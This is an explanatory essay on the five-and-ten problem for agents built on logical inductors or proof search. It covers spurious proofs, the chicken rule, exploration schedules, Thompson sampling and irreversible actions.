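A's estimates are wrong, but they are all well defined. The price of "A outputs 10" is positive on all four days in the table, so A's mistake doesn't come from dividing by zero.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post, William_S, asked whether one could fix the agent by adding traders rich enough to keep the probability of every action above some minimum, so that the misleading trader would lose its wealth. Sam Eisenstat replied that it would lose nothing. Its contracts lapse unless A takes the ten, so raising the probability of that action doesn't help unless A actually takes it now and then. The table shows that the trader's profit is zero whether the price is 20 cents or 1 cent. Only the new traders would lose money, because they would pay 20 cents a share for a sentence that turns out false every time.

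A logical inductor couldn't keep such a minimum anyway. If A takes the five every day, each sentence "A outputs 10 on day n" is disprovable, so their prices must go to zero.

Uncertainty from outside the agent's reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that is confident it will go left but knows that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right. The damage would have many other bad consequences. The agent therefore judges going right by how things would turn out if it were damaged, and goes left no matter what is on the right.

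### The same trap for agents that use proofs

Researchers met this problem before logical inductors existed, in agents that choose by proving theorems about themselves. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I output 5 I receive x, and if I output 10 I receive y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. The agent receives whatever amount it outputs, so it seems that it should never find such a proof.

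An agent that chooses between 5 and 10 by searching for proofs about what it will receive can reject the 10 because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For theories such as Peano arithmetic, the theorem states that if a theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5 it receives 5, and if it outputs 10 it receives 0". Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof, compares 5 with 0, and outputs 5. The first half of P is then true because the agent outputs 5 and receives 5. The second half is true because logic counts an "if" sentence as true when its condition is false, and the agent doesn't output 10. The theory can carry out this argument, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true", and by Löb's theorem it proves P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

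The proof is valid but is called spurious, since its claim about the 10 is true only because the agent doesn't take it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous cousin_it, describes a variant in which the agent receives a proof from a separate program, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its policy in advance.) One action pays 5 and anything else pays 10. The program searches for a proof that the first action pays 5 and that every other action pays at most 5. By Löb's theorem it finds one, so the agent takes the 5. Whoever supplies the proofs can thus lead an agent to a bad action even if the agent acts only on valid proofs.

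This could also happen by accident. Suppose the better payoff comes out of a long computation. A genuine proof that the better action yields 10 has to follow that computation, so it is long. The spurious proof can skip the computation because it relies only on the agent not taking that action. A program that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious proof before the genuine one.

The rich trader's bets on the ten are like the second half of P. Both make a claim that escapes correction because its condition is false, and the condition is false because the agent acted on the claim. The market version is weaker because Löb's theorem forces the proof-searching agent to take the 5 once its search is long enough, while an agent that uses an inductor goes wrong only if the wrong trader happens to have the money.

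### Proving the payoffs in advance

Garrabrant's commenters noticed an easier solution to the toy problem. cousin_it recalled that idealised agents, with an oracle that answers questions about provability, solve problems of this kind without the "chicken rule", which makes an agent take any action it can prove it won't take. He concluded that the fault lay in the inductor's approximation, not in the ideal itself.

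Eisenstat agreed about the example. A's payoff is defined as its output divided by ten, so "if A outputs 10, it receives 10 dollars" has a very short proof. If an inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proven and keeps its prices consistent with the rules of logic, then "A outputs 10" and "A outputs 10 and receives 10 dollars" must have the same price, since neither can be true without the other. Their ratio is 1, so the rich trader cannot change A's estimate of 10 dollars for the ten, and A takes it.

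But he added that the example was only an illustration. Logical inductors are meant for problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what each action pays and has to generalise from earlier cases. Suppose the second bill's value on day n is the output of a long computation that has given 10 dollars every time so far, and that no proof of the value will be available until later. Provability induction makes the price of "if A takes the second bill, it receives 10 dollars" approach 1, but this doesn't correct the conditional price. On day 4 of the table, the "if" sentence has a price of 1 − (0.01 − 0.0002), or about 99 cents, because A is nearly certain not to take the bill, and the conditional price is still 2 cents. The price of "today's second bill is worth 10 dollars" could also be 99 cents without contradicting any other price on that day, because the remaining 1 per cent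 of doubt can lie almost entirely in the cases where A takes the bill.

Eisenstat was more cautious about whether real systems would make this mistake. He wrote that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often consider something like the worst case, such as an adversarial trader with enough money. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called that a difficult question.

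### Does the agent just prefer the five?

One could argue that A makes no mistake. The algorithm lists its traders in an arbitrary order, and traders near the top have more influence. We could describe an inductor with a trader that always favours the five as having a built-in taste for fives, much as people have tastes they didn't reason their way into. On this reading, we made the error, by writing down a payoff of A_n/10 that doesn't fit how A behaves. If we want an agent that takes the ten, we can list the traders in a different order.

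If we only ever see A take the five, its choices fit a preference for the five as well as they fit a false belief. We can tell the two apart once A takes a ten. Suppose a fault makes A output 10 on two days, and the rich trader began with 100 dollars. The trader loses 49 dollars each time and has 2 left, while its opponents have won 98. They can now raise the price of the contracts, so A's estimate for the ten climbs towards 10 dollars, and A takes the ten from then on. A person who prefers tea doesn't usually switch to coffee for life after two cups served by mistake. A switches because its choice of the five rested on a false belief about how many dollars it would receive.

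In this construction, the harmful bias causes no bad predictions that traders without it could profit from. The inductor predicts that A will take the five and receive 5 dollars, and A does. Reordering the traders isn't a general solution either, because the designer would have to know in advance which traders are right about actions nobody has tried.

### Should an agent have probabilities for its own actions?

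The basic agent's formula divides by the probability of its own action, and some philosophers object to that step on principle. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a person who is deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to the options. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Spohn's first argument is that the probabilities people assign to their own acts play no part in their decisions. They consider what each act would bring and how much they would like it, then take the best act, however probable it was. His second argument is that bets can't measure these probabilities. We can usually find out how probable someone thinks an event is by seeing which odds they accept, but this fails for their own acts. Suppose you can take 5 dollars or 10, and I offer you a bet that you will take the 5. If the bet costs 1 dollar and returns 4,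 you refuse, because taking the 5 and winning the bet gives you only 8 dollars. If it costs 94 and returns 100, you accept, because taking the 5 now gives you 11. You have turned down the generous odds and accepted the poor ones. Your choice depended on the bet's net gain, so it doesn't show how probable you thought it was that you would take the 5.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets differently. Suppose you prefer act a to act b, and can buy a bet that pays S if you do a. You would pay any price up to S, since you can do a and collect. Your fair betting rate on a is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, you are certain that you will do a. But someone deciding between a and b has to regard both as serious possibilities. Certainty leaves you with only one option, so a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. Levi claims only that probabilities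 for one's options can't be used to work out expected values, which makes them useless in deciding, not that having them is incoherent. In the decision theories he accepts, an agent uses the probabilities of consequences given each option and needs no probability for the option itself.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, had already criticised these arguments, objecting that a fair rate for an act should come from considering a bet on it alone, not the bet and the act together. Levi replied that a person who considers the bet alone isn't choosing whether to perform the act, so there is no deliberation for a prediction to disturb.

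In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek rejects the thesis outright. He denies that probabilities are betting rates, since a bet can change the event it is about. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less so if a million dollars depended on it. He also finds a gap in Levi's reasoning, because you may be certain that you will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, and you deliberate to find out. He adds that a person who is certain to order the red wine is still able to order the white.

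Hájek adds that the ban would spread to other beliefs. If he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a probability for her worrying, because that would fix the probability of his going. The five-and-ten problem is an extreme case. A's payoff is its output divided by ten, so an inductor with no price for "A outputs 10" couldn't have one for "A receives 10 dollars". It also wouldn't be a logical inductor, since by definition those have a price for every sentence.

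The dispute continued. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), grants that Hájek finds faults in some of the arguments but holds that he misses the most plausible version of the view and the best argument for it. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a core of the thesis and blame some of the disagreement on terminology. (The capitals come from Hájek's label for the thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".)

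Neither side's answer gives an agent built on an inductor sound estimates. If Hájek is right, A may have a probability for taking the ten, but that doesn't make the estimate it divides by that probability any more accurate. If Levi is right, A should use probabilities conditional on each action without deriving them from the probability of the action. Hájek would also prefer to treat conditional probabilities as basic. This removes the division by zero, but A still needs a source for the conditional probabilities. If they are the prices of bets that lapse when A takes the five, the rich trader can still set them.

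## How does exploration help, and why must the agent be unable to foresee it?

The rich trader's bets on the ten are safe only while A never takes the ten. The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes every action a small fraction of the time, whatever its estimates. When the agent estimates an action it would not otherwise choose, it can then use what happened when earlier versions of it took that action.

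### Two rules for exploring

One rule uses a separate source of randomness that signals "explore" each day with a small probability ε, say 2 per cent. When it does, the agent picks one of its actions at random. On all other days it takes the action with the highest estimate. An agent choosing between 5 and 10 dollars then takes each bill on at least about 1 per cent of days.

The other rule needs no separate source, only the agent's own prices. Garrabrant gives it for the five-and-ten problem. On day n, with ε below one half, A goes down this list and stops at the first line that applies:

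1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, take the five.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, take the ten.
3. If E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10), take the five.
4. Take the ten.

Lines 3 and 4 are the old agent. Lines 1 and 2 make A take any action that the inductor thinks too unlikely.

Suppose the estimates always favour the five, as they did under the rich trader. The price of "A outputs 5" is then high, so line 1 doesn't apply, and A takes the ten on exactly the days when the price of "A outputs 10" is below ε. This makes "A outputs 10" a diagonal sentence with threshold ε, so its price tends to ε, and A takes the ten infinitely often. The inductor can't pick out these days in advance, and this unpredictability supplies the randomness.

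The extra traders that William_S proposed kept paying for a sentence that was always false. Under the price rule, A makes the sentence true whenever its price falls below ε, so a trader who buys it then collects a dollar.

### How the rich trader loses its money

Suppose the rich trader starts with 4,000 dollars and its opponents with one dollar between them. The opponents put all their money into contracts on the ten every day and get it back whenever A takes the five. At 2 cents each, they can buy 50 contracts. The first time A explores, these pay 50 dollars, enough to buy 2,500 contracts at the same price. The second time A explores, the opponents collect 2,500 dollars and the trader has 1,501 left, which is too little to hold the price at 2 cents. If both sides now stake everything, the price settles at 2,500/4,001, or about 62 cents. A's estimate for the ten is then about 6.25 dollars,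 which is more than five, so A takes the ten.

That story depends on how much money each side has, but the result holds for every logical inductor. The proof first shows that, for any fixed δ > 0, neither action's price can be below ε − δ on infinitely many days. Suppose the price of "A outputs 10" were. The prices of the two actions add up to nearly 1, and ε is less than one half, so on all but finitely many of those days the price of "A outputs 5" is above ε. Line 1 then doesn't apply but line 2 does, so A takes the ten. A trader could buy a share of "A outputs 10" on each of these days for less than ε − δ and collect a dollar each time, which no logical inductor allows. The same argument works for the five.

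This floor under the prices is what repairs the estimates. The axioms prove that "A outputs 10" and "A outputs 10 and receives 10 dollars" are equivalent, so in any logical inductor the gap between their prices shrinks to zero. It shrank under the rich trader too, from 19.6 cents on day 1 to 0.98 cents on day 4. A's estimate stayed at 20 cents only because the price of "A outputs 10" was shrinking as well, and the estimate depends on the ratio of the two prices. If the price of "A outputs 10" is at least ε and the gap is g, then

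P_n(A receives 10 dollars | A outputs 10) ≥ 1 − g/ε.

With ε = 0.05 and a gap of 0.98 cents, this probability is at least 80 per cent, and A's estimate for the ten is at least 8 dollars. As the gap closes, the estimate for the ten tends to 10 dollars, and the estimate for the five tends to 5 dollars for the same reason.

From some day on, line 3 never applies, and A takes the five only because of line 1. "A outputs 5" is now the diagonal sentence, and its price tends to ε. By the recurring unbiasedness theorem, the share of days on which A has taken the five comes arbitrarily close to ε infinitely often. Garrabrant states this as an upper bound of ε on the lower density of taking the five, which is the lowest level the share keeps returning to. With ε = 0.05, A averages 9.75 dollars a day whenever the share is 0.05, compared with 5 dollars a day under the rich trader.

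The bound covers only the lower density because A can choose five in long runs, just as the program that does the opposite of its forecast goes left in long runs.

The proof also covers Eisenstat's harder case, in which the second bill's value is the output of a long computation. It requires only that each day's payoff can eventually be proved, possibly long after day n.

### Exploration on every hundredth day

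Suppose A explores on a fixed schedule. It takes the ten on days 100, 200, 300 and so on, and on all other days it takes the bill with the higher estimate. A takes the ten infinitely often and receives 10 dollars every time, yet it can keep misjudging the ten forever.

A trader can check almost instantly whether a day's number is a multiple of 100, so the rich trader stays out of the market on those days and sells its contracts on the other 99 of every hundred. On the days it trades, A takes the five, so the contracts lapse and the trader loses nothing. A averages 5.05 dollars a day. If the traders could not predict when the same 1 per cent of exploration would happen, A would take the ten nearly every day and average at least 9.95.

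The inductor does not generalise, even though the ten has paid 10 dollars on every day that anyone has seen it taken. Some traders correctly bet that it always will, but they never become rich enough to outbid the rich trader. On the hundredth days they earn almost nothing because nobody disputes the price, and on the other days their contracts lapse. As before, an inductor that began with the money divided differently might avoid the mistake.

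*Predictable Exploration*, a post on this problem, states that if the inductor can easily foresee the exploration, it can predict which action the agent will take, and its conditional estimates for the other actions are then not guaranteed to be accurate, or even well defined. Adding some forced fives to the timetable doesn't help, because every day the inductor would still be nearly certain that A would leave a particular bill.

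An irregular exploration schedule is no better than a regular one if it is quick to compute. If A explored on prime-numbered days, traders could test whether each day's number is prime. An ordinary random number generator has the same problem. Its output looks patternless to a person, but it is a short, fast program that starts from a stored number. If the program and the number are both part of A's code, a trader can run the generator too.

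A trader can also take advantage of exploration that is only partly unpredictable. If A explored at random but only on even days, the rich trader could trade only on odd days. The agent therefore has to explore unpredictably within every set of days that a trader can pick out. The same problem limits how quickly an agent can reduce its exploration over time.

### What it takes to look random

Garrabrant and colleagues turn this requirement into a definition of pseudorandomness. It uses the truth values t_i and the weights w_i from the theorems on bias, with the weights chosen by an efficient method. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

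(w_1 t_1 + … + w_n t_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) → p as n grows.

In other words, no efficient method of choosing days can pick out a group on which the sentences are true more or less often than p. The timetable fails this test because the sentence "day i is an exploration day" is true on 1 per cent of all days but on every day that is a multiple of 100.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, then P_n(φ_n) → p. Suppose p is 10 per cent but the price falls to 4 cents or less on infinitely many days, and a trader buys on those days. The trader's orders are a weighting generated from the prices, so the definition of pseudorandomness covers them, and in the long run 10 per cent of its shares pay out a dollar each. For every 1,000 shares, it spends at most 40 dollars and collects about 100. It never holds more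 than one share whose sentence is still undecided, so its profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so a logical inductor's price can fall that low on only finitely many days.

To use this for exploration, let A explore on day n if the two digits of π that start at position 2^n are both 0, and let the parity of the next digit decide which bill it takes. A needs exponential time to compute these digits before it can act, but running an inductor is already very slow. Traders have only polynomial time. If they have no shortcut, the signal is pseudorandom with frequency 1 per cent, and the price of "A outputs 10" is eventually at least about half a cent. This lower bound is enough for the argument about estimates to work as before. This time the overall share of forced fives converges to half a per cent, because the definition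 requires convergence.

Nobody has proved that such digits have no shortcut, so this source rests on an assumption. The price rule needs no such assumption, because the price of a diagonal sentence provably tends to its threshold in every logical inductor.

The definition is also too strict to include the clustered sentences described earlier, whose share of truths never settles, even though one half is the right price for them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger theorem that tests the sequence only with "patient" weightings. A weighting is patient if the total weight it places between any day n and a later day f(n) stays below a fixed constant, where f is a function chosen in advance. If f(n) is late enough for the outcome of day n to be known, a million sentences that all depend on one digit can't count as a million separate pieces of evidence under a patient weighting.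 If their digits are hard to predict, the clustered sentences pass this test with frequency one half, and their prices tend to one half. Exploration signals that arrive in long streaks can therefore still have the right price. The theorem also covers frequencies that change from day to day.

### Who can foresee the exploration?

Somebody else may be able to predict a source that the inductor can't. That doesn't matter in the five-and-ten problem, where the payoff doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, but it does when another party predicts the agent. The table compares four sources. An "equal" is a predictor whose forecast is the inductor's own day-n probability, or is no better informed than that probability.

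| Source | The inductor on day n | An equal | A stronger computer that can run day n's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A timetable or a fast generator | foresees it | foresees it | foresees it |
| A long computation, such as a remote digit of π | can't, if there is no shortcut | can't, if there is no shortcut | foresees it |
| The agent's own price | can't | can't | foresees it |
| A physical coin | can't | can't | can't |

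Under the price rule, a predictor with the same computing power as A can estimate that the price of "A outputs 5" is about ε, but its forecast is the same on the days A explores as on the days it doesn't. A learns which action it will take by comparing the exact price with ε. A predictor that has computed the prices for day n to enough decimal places can make the same comparison, which is why Garrabrant treats a much more powerful predictor as able to tell when the agent will explore.

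Matching pennies shows how an agent can lose money when its opponent can predict its moves. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and pays a dollar if they don't. Suppose an agent chooses its move by comparing its own price with one half. An equally powerful opponent can't predict the move better than chance, but a stronger one can compute the price, work out the move and win a dollar every round. An agent that tosses a real coin breaks even on average against both opponents.

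The theory of logical induction doesn't quite cover physical coins. Garrabrant and colleagues note that if tosses of a biased coin decided the truth of a sequence of new sentences, the sequence would be pseudorandom with probability 1. But their framework requires that a computer program can list all the axioms, and no program can list the results of real coin tosses in advance. They say one can build an inductor that receives a fresh random bit each day, but don't develop the idea.

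The stronger computer in the table may also be the agent's own inductor on a later day. An agent could explore according to prices from an earlier day, which an inductor that has run longer can recompute. *Predictable Exploration* considers doing this on purpose.

### The chicken rule

Agents that choose by searching for proofs have a counterpart to exploration that costs them nothing. It appears in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Vladimir Slepnev posted in 2011 under the name cousin_it. His agent uses a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, and an oracle that can tell it whether S proves a given sentence. The agent works in three steps:

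1. If S proves that the agent doesn't take some action a, take a.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u for which S proves "if the agent takes a, it receives u".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev calls the first step playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Vladimir Nesov wrote in a comment that he had worked out the rule some months earlier in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

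Slepnev applies the rule to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's own program, and shows that the agent takes one box. The same proof works for the five-and-ten problem. From the definition of the payoffs alone, S proves "if the agent outputs 10, it receives 10". Suppose S also proved the spurious "if the agent outputs 10, it receives 0". S would then prove that the agent doesn't output 10. The rule's first step would make the agent output 10, and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only truths, it proves no spurious sentence of this kind, and the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes the 10.

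Lines 1 and 2 of the price rule serve the same purpose as those of the proof-based rule, but use "the price is below ε" in place of "S proves that the agent won't". If S proves only truths, an agent using the proof-based rule never has to carry out the first step, because having the rule in its code stops S from proving that it won't take an action. An inductor, however, does post wrong prices, and traders lose money on them only when the agent takes the action. The exploring agent therefore has to take the five about ε of the time, giving up 5 dollars each time.

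Slepnev later remarked that an agent with a halting oracle doesn't need the chicken rule, but he meant an agent that searches differently. His 2011 agent looks for one payoff per action, so it could find a spurious proof rather than the genuine one. Suppose instead that the agent uses the oracle to collect every provable sentence of the form "if the agent takes a, it receives u", for a finite list of possible payoffs, and then takes the action in the sentence with the highest u. In the five-and-ten problem the highest u is 10, since S proves "if the agent outputs 10, it receives 10". The agent may also collect spurious sentences, but they do no harm. It acts only on a sentence with a payoff of 10, and acting on it makes its condition true. If S proves only truths, the agent then receives 10 dollars, so it must have taken the ten.

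This reasoning doesn't carry over to logical inductors. A complete list of proofs can contain both a true and a false claim about the ten, and the agent can ignore the false one. An inductor gives only one conditional estimate for each action, so if that estimate is wrong, the agent has no correct one to use instead. An agent that conditions on its own actions also needs to give each action a probability above zero, which a rule like chicken can ensure.

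One reader of Slepnev's post suggested using randomness in the proof setting too, by giving the agent a very low probability of acting at random. Slepnev answered that when the world contains several copies of the agent, this works as intended only if the copies make the same random choices, which is unrealistic in problems such as the prisoner's dilemma. (In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.) A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* described the chicken rule and exploration as ways of cutting every logical link between the agent's action and anything that predicts it. The commenter added that some of those links are worth keeping, such as a short argument that lets a partner in a prisoner's dilemma foresee that the agent will cooperate.

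## How often must the agent explore?

An agent that explores at a constant rate keeps losing reward, even after its estimates become accurate. In the five-and-ten problem with ε at 5 per cent, the forced fives cost A about 250,000 dollars over a million days. A could avoid most of that loss by exploring less often over time. But the rich trader loses money only when A explores, so if exploration decreases too quickly, the trader stays rich enough to keep A taking the five.

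To compare schedules, suppose that A tosses a coin on each day n and the traders can't predict the result. With probability ε_n, A takes the bill it estimates to be worse. Otherwise, it takes the bill it estimates to be better.

### Two schedules that fade too fast

Suppose A explores on day n with probability ε_n = 2^(−n). The expected number of explorations over all time is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. After day 20, the chance that A ever explores again is less than one in a million. A rich trader that starts to underprice the ten on day 21 will almost certainly never lose a bet.

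Now let ε_n be 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of independent events have an infinite sum, then with probability 1 infinitely many of the events happen, and if the sum is finite, only finitely many do. So A explores infinitely often with probability 1. In the first million days, it can expect to explore about 14 times, at a total cost of only about 70 dollars.

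The rich trader can still survive by betting only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of exploring on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which again add up to 1. There is a 29 per cent chance that A never explores on any of them, and if the trader waits until day 2,048 to begin, its chance of ever losing is about one in a thousand. A then takes the five on nearly every day that is a power of two, however often it has received 10 dollars on other days.

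Powers of two are rare, so A loses little money from this mistake if all days matter equally. But some days may matter more than others. If A's choice on each power of two also set its daily bill until the next one, the trader would keep A paying 5 dollars a day.

The same weakness affects reinforcement learners, agents that learn from rewards which actions to take. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about features of its environment that appear only once every 2^t steps. If the probability falls more slowly, the agent can still miss even rarer features.

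Exploring by price is no safer. Suppose A takes the ten whenever the price of "A outputs 10" is below 1/n. In a reply to a comment on his talk *What Would I Do?* (2020), Garrabrant described a group of traders that defeats this rule on a very sparse set of days, such as the powers of two. One trader keeps the estimate for the ten near zero. Another buys shares of "A outputs 10" to hold their price just above 1/n, so A never explores on those days. The shares are worthless, but buying one on each of those days costs only a little over a dollar in total. With a constant threshold ε, each share would cost at least ε, so no trader could keep buying them indefinitely.

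### Garrabrant's schedule

Garrabrant found a schedule that fades to zero but still explores infinitely often on every set of days that a trader could list. It relies on the fact that there are only countably many efficient programs, so one can give each efficiently computable set of days X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. A's chance of exploring on day n is

ε_n = the sum, over all sets X that contain n, of p(X)/k, where n is the kth day in X.

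A can avoid adding up infinitely many terms by drawing one set at random according to the weights. If day n is the kth day in that set, A explores with probability 1/k; otherwise it doesn't explore.

For example, suppose that the weights include these three:

| Set of days | Weight | Place of day 1,024 in the set | Contribution to the chance of exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 1/2 | 1,024th | 0.0005 |
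| Powers of two | 1/4 | 10th | 0.0250 |
| Perfect squares | 1/8 | 32nd | 0.0039 |

These contributions give A about a 2.9 per cent chance of exploring on day 1,024. Day 1,023 is in only the first of the three sets, so the contributions give A about a 0.05 per cent chance of exploring that day.

A explores infinitely often on every set X. On the kth day of X, it explores with probability at least p(X)/k. The sum p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) is infinite for any positive p(X), so the result follows from the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

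We can prove that the chance of exploring, ε_n, tends to zero by showing that it eventually stays below any margin, say 1 per cent. Finitely many of the sets together carry at least 99.5 per cent of the weight, so the rest can add at most 0.5 per cent to the chance on any day. Each set in the finite group adds at most 1/k times its weight, and k grows as the days go by, so eventually the group also adds less than 0.5 per cent. From then on ε_n is below 1 per cent. The same argument works for any margin, so ε_n tends to zero, and so does the share of days on which A explores. Researchers call this density-zero exploration.

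Under this schedule, the agent explores very rarely on sparse sets. If we count only the three sets in the table, the expected number of explorations on powers of two after day 1,024 stays below 1 until after day 2^500, a number with more than 150 digits.

A trader can also choose its days based on prices, which a list of day numbers doesn't capture. The schedule can cover these traders if it mixes weightings instead of sets. For a weighting w_1, w_2, … with an infinite sum, A explores on day n with chance at least p(w) × w_n/(w_1 + … + w_n). If every weight is 0 or 1, this is the formula for sets.

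### Why no quickly computable rate works

In his reply to the reader of his talk, Garrabrant also wrote that no exploration rate works if it tends to zero and traders can compute it quickly. This is consistent with the mixture being computable, because traders cannot compute it quickly.

If a trader could compute ε_n efficiently, it could bet on the first day when ε_n is below 1/2, the next day when it is below 1/4, the next when it is below 1/8, and so on. These days would form an efficiently computable set on which the chances of exploring add up to less than 1, and a rich trader could survive by betting only on those days. The schedule ε_n = 1/n fails in this way.

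The mixture guarantees infinitely much exploration on every efficiently computable set, so no efficient trader can compute such a list for it. Each trader works within some fixed polynomial time limit, while the mixture contains programs with every polynomial limit. A's exploration rate ε_n tends to zero, but by the same argument no efficiently computable upper bound on ε_n does.

### When the news arrives late

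The proof that A explores infinitely often used independent coin tosses. If A instead explores by price, taking the ten whenever the price of "A outputs 10" is below ε_n, the proof needs a trader, and slow feedback makes the proof harder.

Suppose A took the ten on only finitely many days of a set X with weight 1/4. Then on all but finitely many days of X, the price of "A outputs 10" would be at least 1/(4k), where k is the day's position in X, since A would otherwise have taken the ten. A trader could sell one share on each day of X. Its income would be at least about a quarter of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, and it would pay out on only finitely many shares. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so A must explore infinitely often on X.

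But suppose the outcome of the kth day of X becomes known just before the 2kth day. If the trader sells a share every time, it has about k/2 undecided shares by the kth day, and its possible debt grows without limit. If it keeps to one undecided share at a time, it can sell on the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th days and so on, for a total of ¼(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) dollars, or 50 cents. Neither strategy exploits the market. With a constant threshold, the trader can exploit the market despite the delay, because the price is still as good when it makes its next sale.

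A researcher raised this difficulty in 2018 but later withdrew it, because the schedule already solves the problem. The 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and so on days of X form an efficiently computable set, B, with its own weight p(B). On the jth day of B, the threshold is at least p(B)/j. A trader that sells only on those days earns p(B) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, and never has more than one undecided share. A must therefore explore infinitely often on B, and so also on X, which contains B.

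When delays are longer, B must be sparser. The argument requires an efficiently computable list of days within X, where the outcome of each day becomes known by about the time the next day on the list arrives. The author withdrew the objection under this added assumption, which Garrabrant and colleagues also use in their theorem on unbiasedness from feedback.

### Exploring according to one's own doubts

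After Garrabrant's talk, Stuart Armstrong suggested Thompson sampling as another answer, calling it "more a probability thing than a logic thing". In this method, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it currently thinks each one is, and takes the action that is best if that hypothesis is true.

Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about the ten, that it pays 10 dollars and that it pays nothing, and gives the second a probability of 99 per cent. Under both hypotheses, the five pays 5 dollars. An agent that maximises expected payoff values the ten at 10 cents, so it takes the five each day and learns nothing about the ten. A Thompson sampler takes the ten with a probability of 1 per cent each day. If the ten does pay 10 dollars, the sampler discovers this after about 100 days on average, drops the false hypothesis and never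 takes the five again. If the ten pays nothing, the sampler tries it only once and loses the 5 dollars it would have received from the five that day.

This agent explores when its hypotheses recommend different actions and stops when they agree, so it doesn't need a schedule. If the hypotheses disagreed only about powers of two, it would explore only on powers of two.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved a result of this kind for general environments in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). Their agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the future rewards the agent cares about, and then picks again. If the true environment is one of a countable list of candidates, each with a positive initial probability, the expected gap between the value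 of the agent's policy and the best value achievable from its current position tends to zero.

Leike and colleagues' method draws a hypothesis at random, and each hypothesis predicts everything that will follow from every action. An agent built on a logical inductor can't simply draw a trader instead, because a trader may bet on only one kind of sentence and so may not determine what the agent should do.

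Thompson sampling can also be wasteful, because it always takes an action that is best under some hypothesis. Suppose a suitcase has a six-digit lock. Each day, the agent can guess the combination, for a reward of 10 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, or pass, for a reward of 9 and the chance to test one combination. Passing is clearly better until the agent knows the combination. But if each of the million combinations is a separate hypothesis, passing is not the best action under any of them. The agent guesses every day and, even if it never repeats a guess, gets 8 less per day than it would by passing, for about 500,000 days on average.

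### Actions that nobody can undo

All the schedules so far assume that a bad choice reduces only that day's payoff. Suppose A can also press a button that ends all its payoffs forever. Garrabrant's schedule tests every action infinitely often, so A will eventually press the button.

If A explores less, it is less likely to press the button, but the rich trader is also less likely to lose its bets. If A's chances of exploring add up to 1 per cent over all time, exploration has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever making it press the button, and at most a 1 per cent chance of ever testing a false estimate of the ten. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the underlying difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to high reward for ever and another to low reward for ever, and the agent can't observe anything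 beforehand that distinguishes them. No learning method can guarantee a good result in this situation without some further assumption.

Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every course of action. In any computable environment, such an agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. Suppose it tried some course of action only finitely often. Then there is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which one more try would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would never make that try, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.

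Cohen and colleagues conclude that, unless the true environment already offers near-maximal reward for ever, any event the agent could bring about either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to cause. If one such event is the agent's destruction, and each try carries a 1 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7 per cent. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because it has lost so much power.

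Leike and colleagues' theorem covers Thompson sampling. To show that their agent's total loss, compared with the best informed policy from the start, grows more slowly than time, they have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Asymptotic optimality doesn't require recovery, because a trapped agent does as well as any agent could from there. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

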